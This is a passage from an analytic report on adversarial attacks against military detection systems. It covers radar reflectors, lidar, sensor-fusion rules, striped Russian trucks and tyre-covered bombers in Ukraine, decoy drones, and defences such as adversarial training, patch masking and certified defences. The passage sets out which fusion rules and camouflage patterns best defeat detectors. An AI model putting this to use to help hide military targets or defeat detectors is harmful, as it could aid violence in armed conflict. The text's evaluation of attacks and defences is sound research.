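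Some earlier designs put bright spots in a vehicle's radar shadow, where no pulse arrives for a reflector to send back. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) avoided this by allowing added objects only on the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues simulate the pulses, echoes and image formation, which is more realistic. But they add the reflectors' image to the vehicle's, which leaves out pulses that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors and cases where the vehicle blocks a reflector.

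### Lidar

Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points, each with a distance. Ink can change how much light comes back but not how long it takes, so a flat printed sheet still appears flat. To mislead a model that processes the point cloud, an attacker can add boxes or panels that alter an object's outline, or use very dark or mirror-like surfaces, which may send so little light back to the sensor that points go missing.

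The number of points a lidar records on an object limits both what it can recognise and how an attacker can fool it. A lidar that fires a pulse every 0.2 degrees places its points about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 70 centimetres apart at 200 metres. At 200 metres, the side of a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres high would return around 40 points. Small attachments would mostly fall between those points, but a tarpaulin over a frame could change the whole outline. Most research on misleading shapes has concerned self-driving cars, which use lidar at short range, so we don't yet know how well such shapes would hide a truck from a drone.

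### Two ways to combine sensors

A system can combine sensors at different stages. In early fusion, one network receives the data from all the sensors, or features extracted from that data, and produces a single set of bounding boxes. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a rule combines their results.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2022 that combining sensors would probably defeat adversarial attacks, since each attack was limited to one type of sensor. They pointed out that a printed patch over a target would not fool a radar or a system that intercepts radio signals. That still seems right for a colour camera paired with radar, because none of the patterns described here was designed for both. The argument has become weaker for a colour camera paired with a thermal one.

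Long and colleagues designed their boards for that pair, and Huang and colleagues designed patches for it too. Each patch is a disc divided like a dartboard, with each field filled by one of about 20 industrial materials that differ in colour and emissivity. A search inspired by natural selection looks for arrangements that work in both bands. In simulated snow, desert and city scenes at night, the patches succeeded 54 to 59 percent of the time, depending on the detector, compared with 15 to 21 percent for an earlier design. Against YOLOv11, patches computed for other detectors succeeded 36 to 41 percent of the time, about half the rate of a patch computed for YOLOv11 itself.

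Huang and colleagues simulated the patches for these tests rather than building them. Their simulation leaves out reflected radiation, so the contrast between materials stays the same in any weather, but on a real vehicle it could fade.

### How many sensors the attacker has to fool

With late fusion, the answer depends on the rule for combining the detectors' outputs. Suppose a system has a colour camera, a thermal camera and a radar, each with its own detector.

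| The system reports a target if | To hide a real truck, fool | To pass off a decoy, fool |
|---|---|---|
| any one sensor detects it | all three | one |
| at least two detect it | two | two |
| all three detect it | one | all three |

When a system combines several sensors, a rule that makes hiding harder also makes decoys more effective, and vice versa. An army that fears missing a launcher would accept a detection from any sensor, so a decoy could succeed by fooling just one. If the army is more worried about striking a school bus, it would require all the sensors to agree, and a patch that fools one of them could be enough to hide a launcher.

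On edited images, a pattern designed by Long and colleagues hid vehicles from YOLOv5 69.2 percent of the time in visible light and 73.8 percent in thermal images. The paper's overall figure of 71.5 percent is the average of the two. It does not show how often the pattern hid the same vehicle in both, which a defender needs to know.

If the failures were independent, both cameras would fail on 0.692 × 0.738, or 51 percent, of vehicles, and the pattern would defeat a system that accepts a detection from either camera that often. At least one camera would fail on 1 − 0.308 × 0.262, or 92 percent, of vehicles, which is how often the pattern would defeat a system that requires a detection from both. The true figures could differ, because a vehicle that is hard to see in one band may also be hard to see in the other. Depending on how much the failures overlap, the pattern would defeat the system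 that accepts either detection 43 to 69 percent of the time.

Long and colleagues also computed a pattern without modelling how colours heat up. It succeeded 41.3 percent of the time in visible light and 20.7 percent in thermal images. On the same assumption of independence, it would beat the either-camera rule 9 percent of the time and the both-cameras rule 53 percent of the time. Although it seldom works in thermal images, it would therefore do slightly better against the both-cameras rule than the two-band pattern does against the either-camera rule.

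Other late-fusion systems average the sensors' scores. Suppose a truck scores 0.8 on a thermal camera and paint lowers its score on the colour camera to 0.1. The average is 0.45, below a detection threshold of 0.5, so fooling the colour camera alone hides the truck. If the thermal score were 0.95, the average would be 0.525 and the system would still detect the truck.

Early fusion has no explicit rule to examine. The network learns during training how much to rely on each sensor, and this can vary between scenes. If it relies mainly on the colour camera by day, a printed patch may be enough to fool the system, even though the thermal image shows the truck clearly. A buyer can find out only by testing the combined system with each sensor attacked separately and then with all of them attacked together.

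A majority vote also works worse when one of the sensors has nothing to detect. Zhang and colleagues imagined a system with a camera, a radar and a radio receiver. If a truck keeps its radio off, the receiver can't detect it, so the crew needs to fool only the camera or the radar.

### When several sensors fail together

Zhang and colleagues use a fatal accident to show the danger of relying on a majority vote among sensors. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with lidar, radar and a camera killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to their reading of the official investigation, two of the three systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. A person pushing a bicycle was an unusual input for more than one of the models.

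The car's software seems to have accepted a detection from any single sensor, and it did not require a majority of them to agree. In the last 5.6 seconds it reclassified the woman at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

The case suggests how an attack could work, although nobody was attacking the car. If a system starts a new track whenever an object's label changes, a pattern that only makes the label keep switching between "truck" and "building" could prevent the software from following the truck, even though it still detects the truck in every frame. Zhang and colleagues recommend matching each new detection to known objects regardless of its current label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

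### Telling decoys from vehicles

Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work, but one of their radar simulations is relevant. When they scattered corner reflectors at random across the scene, the detector's mean average precision stayed at 57 percent. If the detector had confidently mistaken many of the reflectors for vehicles, the false alarms would have lowered that figure. A bare reflector therefore seems to be a poor decoy, at least for this model. A better one would probably need several reflecting parts, spaced like those of a real vehicle.

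High accuracy on real vehicles does not show that a model would reject such a decoy. The five classifiers that Lemeire and colleagues tested identified the vehicle type correctly in about 99 percent of MSTAR images. But a classifier that must assign every image to one of ten vehicle types would label even a crude dummy as a vehicle. Testing decoys requires a detector that can leave an object unmarked, and images of both dummies and real vehicles.

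In thermal images, a dummy truck without a heat source lacks the warm engine, exhaust and wheels of a truck that has just stopped. A detector trained to require those signs would be better at rejecting such dummies, but it would also miss real trucks that had cooled.

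## What has been seen in the war in Ukraine

The public evidence from Ukraine is mostly photographs, satellite images and opinions about them. It shows fairly well what soldiers have painted, parked or launched, but observers, often in other countries, usually have to infer why. Nobody has published a measurement of how any of these methods affected a detector.

### The zebra trucks

Reports of the striped trucks date from at least 30 May 2026, when the Ukrainian site Defense Express described a single KamAZ, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. The next day, www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) linked the paint to the Hornet drone, citing only "available information". SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era 'Dazzle' Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026) says the photographed truck's location is unknown. No public figure exists for how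 many trucks carry the paint, and it is unclear whether commanders ordered it or drivers thought of it themselves.

Accounts of what the paint is for come from Russian military bloggers and outside experts, not from the Russian army. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, quotes one blogger who called the paint an attempt to confuse the drones' guidance systems. Another blogger named the Hornet, which he said uses AI in the last phase of its flight, but Newdick thinks the paint is meant for the search phase. A test for the search phase would check whether the software marks the truck, while a test for the last phase would check whether it loses a lock it already has.

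The Russians had a strong motive to try almost anything. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) relays complaints by pro-war bloggers in late May that cheap drones were reaching 150 kilometres behind the front. Freight traffic on the main road to Crimea had been restricted since 21 May. Oko Gora, a group of open-source investigators, counted more than 60 trucks burned on two other roads over three weeks that month. Paint is cheap, so a crew under such pressure might reasonably use it without proof that it works.

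Humphreys' point is that the paint pushes the trucks out of distribution. His laboratory at the University of Texas added in July that vision models are often brittle, meaning that they rely on very specific features (Radionavigation Lab, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026). De Cubber gives a more specific reason in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. Russian vehicles tend to share the same camouflage and markings, so a model trained on pictures of them may learn the paint as part of what makes a truck Russian. Stripes would then remove a cue the model depends on. Humphreys still expects any one paint job to have only a "brief shelf life", according to Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026).

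### Doubts on both sides

Some of the sharpest scepticism came from Russian commentators. The channel Military Informant thought the stripes unlikely to affect current algorithms, though it said this could only be settled in practice. The blogger Kirill Fedorov considered them useless against a drone flown by a person. Another channel, Two Majors, joked that the paint could help only a KamAZ truck "driving in a herd of zebras". These writers support the Russian war effort and had no obvious reason to belittle a Russian countermeasure, so their doubts are more interesting than the same doubts from Kyiv would be. But they don't appear to have had any data from the drones.

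According to Charter 97, Two Majors reported an experiment in which three general-purpose AI services, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, all recognized the truck in a picture and noticed its camouflage. This is weak evidence about a Hornet, because these services run on large computers in data centres. A drone's detector has to work quickly on whatever hardware fits on board, often with a truck that fills few pixels. In Lou and colleagues' simulations, too, camouflage was much less effective against large models than small ones. Two Majors also said that the Hornet's simpler machine vision would have no trouble with the stripes, but it described no test of the drone.

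Major Mykola Kolesnyk, commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint "will not prevent us in any way" from burning the trucks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) gives no figures to support this. He could be right even if the paint fools the software, provided his pilots find the trucks by eye. He also has good reason to discourage the Russians from painting more trucks.

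A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, was more guarded, telling RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukrainian developers were adapting their systems in response. This suggests the developers took the new paint seriously, but the spokesperson did not say what they had changed. There is no public confirmation that anyone has retrained a model on striped trucks or compared its performance before and after.

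Even paint that fails to fool machine vision may make extra work for Ukraine. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that the tactic suits a war of attrition, in which each side tries to waste the other's resources. She also warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might start to flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Developers would have to check for such errors each time the pattern changed.

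### What the operator sees

The same Brave1 spokesperson said a human always authorizes a strike. One Hornet operator can supervise several drones at once. In July, Humphreys' laboratory still described battlefield drones as flown by remote human operators.

The main objection to the paint is that people notice it easily. Newdick argues that the scheme is worth using only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. How much this matters depends on how the drone operator works. A pilot who flies one drone and watches its video the whole way will probably notice the stripes, but someone supervising five drones may look closely at a feed only when the software has marked something in it.

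Human authorization is therefore a poor safeguard against missed targets. An operator can stop a drone from striking the wrong object, but if the detector misses a real target, the operator is never asked to authorize a strike.

Marijan notes that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones, and that stripes may not fool the thermal cameras. Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, adds that the result would depend on how the two kinds of data are combined and on whether the paint reduces the heat a truck gives off. Nobody has published thermal pictures of a striped truck beside a plain one, which would settle the question about the paint.

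### A military truck dressed as a civilian one

Soon after the first photographs of stripes, a different disguise appeared. Khomenko, in *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones*, cites an 8 June report from Krymskyi Veter, a group that monitors Crimea. Its observers saw a military Ural-4320 in the north of the peninsula, repainted and modified to look like a commercial dump truck. The driver wore civilian clothes, but the truck still had its military number plates.

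The group also said Russia's Dnepr Group of Forces had ordered wider use of civilian vehicles to carry fuel. Separate footage showed passenger cars loaded with fuel canisters, reportedly for military units in the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region.

The stripes make a truck look unlike anything in the training pictures, while the dump-truck disguise makes it look like something very common. If the drone's target list leaves out civilian dump trucks, as De Cubber would presumably want, a detector could work perfectly and still label the disguised truck a dump truck and ignore it. The disguise might also fool a human operator, who is unlikely to be able to read a number plate from a drone. Adding dump trucks to the list would allow the drone to target disguised trucks, but it would also endanger civilians who drive real ones.

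One truck in Crimea is not enough evidence to conclude that the Russians found the stripes useless and switched to something else. Different units may have tried different things in the same weeks, and Krymskyi Veter did not report how many disguised trucks got through.

### Tyres on bombers

The tyres on Russian aircraft are better documented than the striped trucks, most of which have no known place or approximate date. The tyres appeared in about August 2023, and a satellite photograph from 28 August shows them on the wings and central fuselage of a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 air base. A photograph of a tyre-covered Su-34, a smaller strike aircraft, also appeared on the Russian Telegram channel Fighterbomber. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* establishes its place and approximate date from a satellite image taken on 6 September, which shows an aircraft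 in exactly the same parking place at a base near Voronezh.

The purpose of the tyres is less certain. Experts suggested to CNN that they were makeshift protection against drones. One defence analyst, quoted in Crooks and Liars' *Russia Mocked For Putting Car Tires On Planes To Protect From Drones* (2023), said the Russians were trying to "up-armor" planes that were otherwise easy targets. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggests instead that the tyres were meant to break up the aircraft's heat signature and confuse cruise missiles that find their target by matching images. Ukraine had just begun to use its Neptune anti-ship missile against targets on land, and SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* attributes the tyres to this.

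The nearest thing to an official explanation of the tyres came from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. She was speaking about AI models and their training data in September 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and gave the tyres as an unclassified example. With tyres on top of the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

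The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated Moore's statement as confirmation of its theory, but the statement is weaker evidence than that. Moore was well placed to know how American models handle such pictures, and her wording suggests that somebody had tested one on them. However, she named no model, gave no error rate, and could not speak for the Russians. Russia has given no details, according to Xataka On's *Russia Has Been Camouflaging Some of Its Fighters and Bombers With Tires*.

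A missile that matches images may also be a different kind of system from the models Moore described. It may compare the view from its seeker with a stored picture of one particular target, whereas a detector is trained on many pictures to recognise aircraft in general. Tyres might disrupt either system without disrupting the other. They might also set off a small drone's warhead slightly farther from the wing. All of these explanations fit the same satellite photographs, and more than one could be true.

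The War Zone called the tyres' effect unknown in 2023, and SlashGear later noted that Russia had not said whether they worked. Crews kept using them, but that proves little because old tyres cost almost nothing. The tyres became widely known in June 2025, when Ukraine attacked several bomber bases with small drones in Operation Spider's Web. Losses of tyre-covered bombers would not settle the question either, because tyres that are useless against a small drone steered by a person could still work against a missile that matches images.

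Outsiders could test part of Moore's claim. Satellite companies have photographed the same types of aircraft with and without tyres, so a researcher could run a public detector on both sets of images and count how many aircraft it misses in each. This would measure the public detector's error rate, but not that of a Neptune missile.

People have attributed different purposes to the paint on Russian warships. Newdick writes that ships based in Crimea received special shading to break up their silhouettes, for the same reason as the tyres. In RUSI's *Russia is painting dark stripes on its warships*, the naval specialist Sidharth Kaushal describes how such paint could deceive the operator of a sea drone. If he is right, the stripes are traditional camouflage meant to fool a person watching a screen.

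### Decoys that fooled people

Decoys are much older than computer vision. Finabel mentions the "Quaker guns" of the American Civil War, wooden imitations of cannon. In Ukraine, too, the clearest successes have been decoys that fooled people.

In one case from early in the full-scale war, footage described in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, shows Russian tanks attacking a Ukrainian trench line south of Kharkiv. Mannequins in the trench drew the fire. Unlike with the trucks and the tyres, the effect is visible, because the shells landed around the dummies. It was presumably the tank crews who mistook them for soldiers.

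In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes a case he took part in. On the night of 5 January 2025, he was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. His side did not know whether it still held a certain trench, but it knew that the Russians were listening to its radio. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench, and the response revealed who held it. Two minutes after the call, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to search the position, with a third, unarmed person who was apparently a prisoner.

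This is good evidence because the response was quick and specific. A false signal was followed by an action that made sense only if somebody had believed the signal, and a camera recorded the action. None of the cases involving paint or tyres has all three. But the false signal was a voice on the radio and it fooled soldiers, so this case doesn't show that machine vision can be fooled.

### Decoy drones

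The largest use of decoys in the war is in the air. Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed drones, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, along with its armed Shahed and Geran drones. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects a strong radar echo and makes them look enough like armed drones on radar that defenders treat them as threats. Maurin cites press reports that decoys have made up half of the drones launched at Ukraine.

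The cost of shooting down a decoy depends heavily on what the defender fires. A decoy costs less than $10,000, by Maurin's account, and a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand dollars and several million. A defender who shoots down a $10,000 decoy with a $500,000 missile spends fifty times the decoy's price. With a Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone priced at $2,500, the defender spends a quarter of the decoy's price. Ukraine could improve that ratio with a cheaper interceptor, without having to recognize the decoys. It has also built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

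These decoys clearly affect the defence, but they don't show that anything has fooled a classifier. The radar correctly records a strong echo. Software, a person or both must then decide what the echo means, and Maurin does not say how that work is divided. An officer who orders a shot at every drone-sized echo because he cannot risk ignoring one may not have been fooled, since he may know that half of the drones are probably empty.

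Euromaidan Press reports that Russian forces have also painted the outlines of aircraft on the ground at military sites to misdirect strikes. From directly above, a good painting could have the right shape and size, but it would have no height and cast no shadow, so a view from the side or when the sun is low might give it away. It is not publicly known whether any drone or missile has targeted one of these paintings.

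### Maurin's argument about classifiers

Maurin thinks armies should now try to deceive the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides, as well as the enemy commander. He wants units at every level, from section to corps, to coordinate false signals with their real movements. He judges success by two criteria that can in principle be measured: whether the opponent spends more on engaging a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and whether the deceiver gains freedom to act.

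He writes that the radio call produced a human reaction, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He adds that not every targeting chain is automated. He has a commercial interest, since he founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys. Its products are firmware and other software that imitate the signatures of military units, so at least some of them presumably rely more on electronic signals than on appearance.

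He argues that a new false signature may fool a classifier for a while because the training data did not include it. Once the opponent has trained the classifier on confirmed examples, it will recognize the fake. Even then, he suggests, the decoy will use up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity before the classifier rejects it. He calls both outcomes hypotheses.

The second seems stronger for people than for software. An analyst who spends two minutes on each of 300 dummy vehicles loses ten hours. A detector that processes many frames a second may reject the same dummies in almost no time, as long as its confidence is low enough that nobody has to check. The decoys that waste the most time are therefore likely to be those that the model scores as uncertain and passes to a person. An army could test Maurin's idea by counting those referrals with and without decoys in the scene.

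### Dazzle ships and Kosovo

Earlier wars show that the effect of deception is hard to measure even afterwards. Charter 97 writes that submarines still torpedoed dazzle-painted ships in the First World War, and attacked them more often because they were easier to see. But the paint was meant to spoil a submariner's aim, so the way to judge it is to compare the share of attacks that hit painted ships with the share that hit unpainted ships of similar size and speed on similar routes. In Kosovo in 1999, the Yugoslav army set out dummy tanks and guns for NATO's aircraft to bomb. NATO reported that September that it had successfully struck 93 tanks. Newsweek reported the following May that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14 destroyed. We can't work out from the difference how many bombs the decoys drew, because pilots may also have missed, hit the same tank twice,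 or damaged tanks that the army later towed away. In occupied Ukraine, investigators can't search the ground as they did in Kosovo.

### Why the misses go uncounted

When a detector fails to detect a striped truck, there is nothing for an outsider to photograph. The driver arrives safely and cannot tell whether a drone missed him or no drone was there. If a drone burns the truck, the video may be online within hours. Ukrainian units have good reason to publish hits, and the pictures of painted trucks come largely from Russian channels that post whatever they find interesting. Neither side publishes a count of all the trucks that used a road, so the published footage cannot show how often the paint works.

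Even a complete list could mislead. Suppose that in one month 1,000 plain trucks and 100 striped ones drive the same road, and drones burn 50 of the plain trucks and 2 of the striped ones. The paint seems to have cut the loss rate by more than half, from 5 percent to 2 percent. But if striped trucks were as likely to burn as plain ones, two or fewer losses out of 100 would still happen by chance about 12 percent of the time. The comparison also assumes that both groups drove at the same hours, with the same cargo and the same protection. A commander who paints his most valuable trucks may also send them at night or put nets on them, and losses prevented by darkness or nets would then be wrongly attributed to the paint.

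Outsiders also don't know which detector a given drone carries, what confidence threshold it uses, or when its makers last updated it. Stripes could have worked in May and stopped working after an update in June, and photographs from both months would look alike.

Still, a single well-documented case can rule out some claims. A video of one striped truck burning proves that the paint does not make a truck safe, but it doesn't prove that the detector recognized the truck unless the software is also known to have found the target without a person's help.

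Ukraine could probably find out whether the stripes work. People could mark every truck, striped or plain, in its units' drone video, and developers could then run the detector on the same frames and compare how many of each it found. Ukraine would have good reason to keep the result secret. If the stripes worked, publishing it would encourage the Russians to paint more trucks, and if they didn't, Ukraine might prefer that the Russians keep painting.

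## Defences, and the obstacles an attacker faces

A truck painted to mislead a drone's detector can still be found. The drone can look again or use a second sensor, its makers can make the detector harder to fool, and an analyst may notice what the software missed. In the 2022 RAND study, the source of several tests described earlier, Zhang and colleagues examined how much danger remains after such defences. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

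### RAND's search for a hidden asset

In a hypothetical scenario, one side searches for a single valuable enemy asset with a camera, a synthetic aperture radar and a receiver that intercepts radio traffic. People have time to review only a small part of the data, so AI models search all of it, a fusion system compares their results, and analysts review whatever the models flag. The other side wants to keep the models from flagging its asset.

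To find out what an attacker must know to hide from a searcher's classifier, the team used CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and dogs. The classifier labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The attacker then altered pictures under five conditions, each with a different level of knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
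|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Complete secrecy about the model gained the searcher only ten percentage points. But the attacker could change every pixel, and the team suspected that the pictures were so uniform that any substitute model would resemble the real one. Secrecy probably helps more outdoors. Chen and colleagues' foil patches, for example, lost most of their effect on a newer detector.

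The team also tried keeping spare models in reserve, in case an opponent stole the one in use. Splitting the training data among three models left each with an accuracy of 10 to 12 percent under the black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way weakened the attacks, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 20 percent.

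In the desert trial, the patches made two models draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one when it was seen from about 100 feet (30 metres) up. An operator would still have seen the Jeep marked, and the effect disappeared higher up. The team inferred that a working patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle.

That conclusion depends on distance. The study compares its trial with a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet, up to 250 kilometres from the target. A small attack drone comes much closer, so the football field is a poor guide for low-flying drones. Du and colleagues greatly lowered a detector's scores from 60 metres with a sheet little more than a metre wide.

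Zhang and colleagues also recommended running models at several image resolutions and combining the results, since a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. They based this on the Jeep's failure and did not test it. It should help against a pattern tuned to one size, but later designers routinely vary the size when computing a pattern. Enlarging an image also doesn't add detail that the camera missed. Combining different sensors remains a bigger obstacle for attackers, though less so when the sensors are colour and thermal cameras.

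### Looking more than once

Suppose a detector marks a patched truck in only 20 percent of the frames that a drone films. If each frame were independent of the others, the chance of at least one detection in 20 frames would be

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 0.988

or about 99 percent. At 30 frames a second, the drone would need two-thirds of a second. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about a much stronger patch. Even if it worked in 99 percent of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough for clever software to follow it. A note adds that this assumes uncorrelated errors.

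Real frames are correlated because the drone hardly moves in a thirtieth of a second, so the angle, the light and the number of pixels on the truck stay almost the same. If the paint fools the detector in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose the 20 frames are four groups of five identical pictures. The drone then has four independent chances, and the probability of a detection is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. If all 20 frames were identical, the probability would be 20 percent.

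The tracking software's rule for accepting a detection also matters. Suppose a detector raises false alarms in 1 percent of frames, independently from frame to frame. It would raise at least one in 18 percent of 20-frame clips, which is far too many for an operator watching a busy road. Requiring three detections in a row cuts that share to about 0.002 percent, but also makes it easier to hide a truck.

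| The system reports the truck after | Independent frames | Four groups of five identical frames |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 99% | 59% |
| Any three detections in 20 frames | 79% | 59% |
| Three detections in a row | 11% | 59% |

With independent frames, the strictest rule reduces the chance of finding the truck from 99 to 11 percent. With grouped frames, the rule makes no difference, because one good view produces five detections in a row. A tracker that accepts any three detections in 20 frames does well in both cases, and with independent frames it would raise a false alarm in only about 0.1 percent of clips. A buyer choosing a rule needs to know how a detector's misses cluster in real video, which an average over all frames, such as the one Du and colleagues published, does not show.

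### Training on attacked pictures

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested several rounds of adversarial training with YOLOv10 and pictures of people. In each round they computed new patches against the current detector, then retrained it on those patches.

Without patches, the detector's average precision was 0.59. Plain grey patches of the same size lowered it to 0.52 by covering part of the person. In the simplest version of the contest, with one new patch per round, computed patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average across all rounds. The hardened detectors resisted the patches better than the original did but never fully recovered.

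Detectors trained only on the newest patches became worse at resisting those from the previous round. Keeping every earlier patch in the training set solved this. However, patches then computed against the hardened detectors also tended to work better on 21 other, unhardened detectors. An army that hardens the detector on one drone may therefore push its opponent towards patterns that work better against the army's other drones.

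Hardening barely reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it requires a lot of computation. Computing one patch took about three and a half hours on a high-end graphics card. *IPG* (2025), which looks for ways to produce training patches with less computation, calls it impractical to compute a new one at every training step because a patch can appear in so many positions.

A defence that stops existing patterns may fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and computes a pattern to beat it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested this by filming two people turning in circles in printed shirts and trousers. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no "person" box that scored above 0.5 and overlapped the person by more than half. The table shows success rates against Faster R-CNN with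 some of the nine defences tested.

| Defence | Clothes computed against the undefended detector | Clothes computed against three versions of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| Limiting unusually strong signals inside the network (FNC) | 95% | 98% |
| Smoothing areas of sharp contrast (LGS) | 28% | 83% |
| Filtering areas of dense, irregular detail (IDBD) | 25% | 70% |
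| Finding and removing patches (SAC) | 96% | 96% |

The team computed the clothes against the undefended detector, a version with adversarial training and a version with FNC. The clothes also beat LGS and IDBD, two defences left out of the computation, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which defence is in use. Clothes computed against the adversarially trained detector alone beat it 77 percent of the time.

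That detector had trained on faint noise, not patches, so its defeat is weaker evidence against the kind of training that Bayer and colleagues used. The clothes also worked less well from the side and, against most defences, from farther away. Their wearers were a few metres from the camera, much closer than a drone would normally be.

### Finding the patch and covering it

Other defences try to find the patch and blank it out before the picture reaches the detector. Some use a second model trained on examples of patches. Others look for areas with more contrast or irregular detail than a normal scene has, or use a generative model (one trained to reproduce ordinary pictures) to find areas that do not fit. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences on 94,000 pictures with 94 kinds of patch.

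The patches lowered average precision for people to 31 percent, averaged over 11 detectors. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77 percent and took 71 milliseconds per picture, or about 14 pictures a second. PAD did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per picture, too slow for any attack drone. PAD also did worse with printed patches filmed by a phone, because it often misidentified people as patches and erased them.

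Adaptive attackers easily got past SAC. They had more trouble with PAD, whose large model makes it hard to calculate how a change to the patch would affect the result. This protection is fragile because some attacks don't need that calculation. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes one that needs only a detector's scores. It tries small changes, keeps those that help, and enlarges the patch when progress stalls. It suppressed detection in 77.5 percent of cases, with patches that typically covered 8.3 percent of the area, but it computes a separate patch for each picture. Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, also held up fairly well against adaptive attackers. They look for properties that a patch seems to need, so an attacker who removes those properties weakens the patch.

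Masking works badly against large patterns. Zheng and colleagues found that defences located larger patches more easily but recovered fewer of the people wearing them. Masking the pattern on a fully painted truck would hide the whole truck. In the clothing trial, SAC had exactly the same results as no defence, presumably because it had learned to look for separate patches rather than patterned clothes.

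Military users have an easier task than the one these benchmarks test, because if the software can report the patch, it does not need to restore the bounding box around the truck. Van Etten's patch detector, described earlier, did this well for most designs, and an analyst would have good reason to look at a vehicle with a patch on it.

### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, on certain pictures, no patch within stated limits can defeat it. The proof covers patches not yet invented, so knowing how the defence works does not help an attacker defeat it on those pictures, as *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out.

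The main example for detectors is ObjectSeeker, which Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) built to work with any existing detector. It splits the picture at each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines in turn and runs the detector once with each side blanked out, for 120 runs in all. Some runs remove the whole patch, and if one of those leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can find it. A final step merges duplicate boxes in a way that a patch cannot exploit.

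In the main tests, the attacker could use one square patch covering 1 percent of the image. For every certified object, ObjectSeeker was guaranteed to produce a box of the right class covering at least part of the object, whatever the patch showed and wherever the attacker put it within an allowed area. On a standard set of photographs with 20 classes of object, the better of two detectors had this guarantee for 68 percent of objects when the patch had to be far from the object, 55 percent when it could be close, and 22.5 percent when it could lie on the object. On a harder set with 80 classes, the shares were 35, 25 and 12 percent.

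A truck seen from the air is a difficult case. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square patch covering 1 percent of the image is 144 pixels wide. At 10 centimetres per pixel, that is about 14 metres on the ground, enough to cover an 8-metre truck completely. A defender could ask for a guarantee against a smaller patch, but the vertical lines would be about 62 pixels apart and the truck is only 80 pixels long. At most two lines would cross the truck, leaving few ways to hide the patch while keeping part of the truck in view. No guarantee of this kind can protect against paint over the entire truck, because blanking out the pattern would hide the truck too.

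A convoy with several patches also exceeds the one-patch limit. Xiang and colleagues extended the method to two patches by combining masks in pairs, but with patches half as large, the share of objects with a guarantee against patches lying on them fell to 5 percent. The number of runs also grows very quickly as patches are added. Even the one-patch version needs several graphics processors to keep up with video, and a cheap drone is unlikely to carry them.

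Some defences without a proof of robustness do better against known attacks than defences with one. When Zheng and colleagues put one patch on each picture, average precision was 87 percent with NutNet, which has no proof, and 69 percent with ObjectSeeker, which has one. A new attack could defeat NutNet, but ObjectSeeker's guarantee would still hold for the objects it covers.

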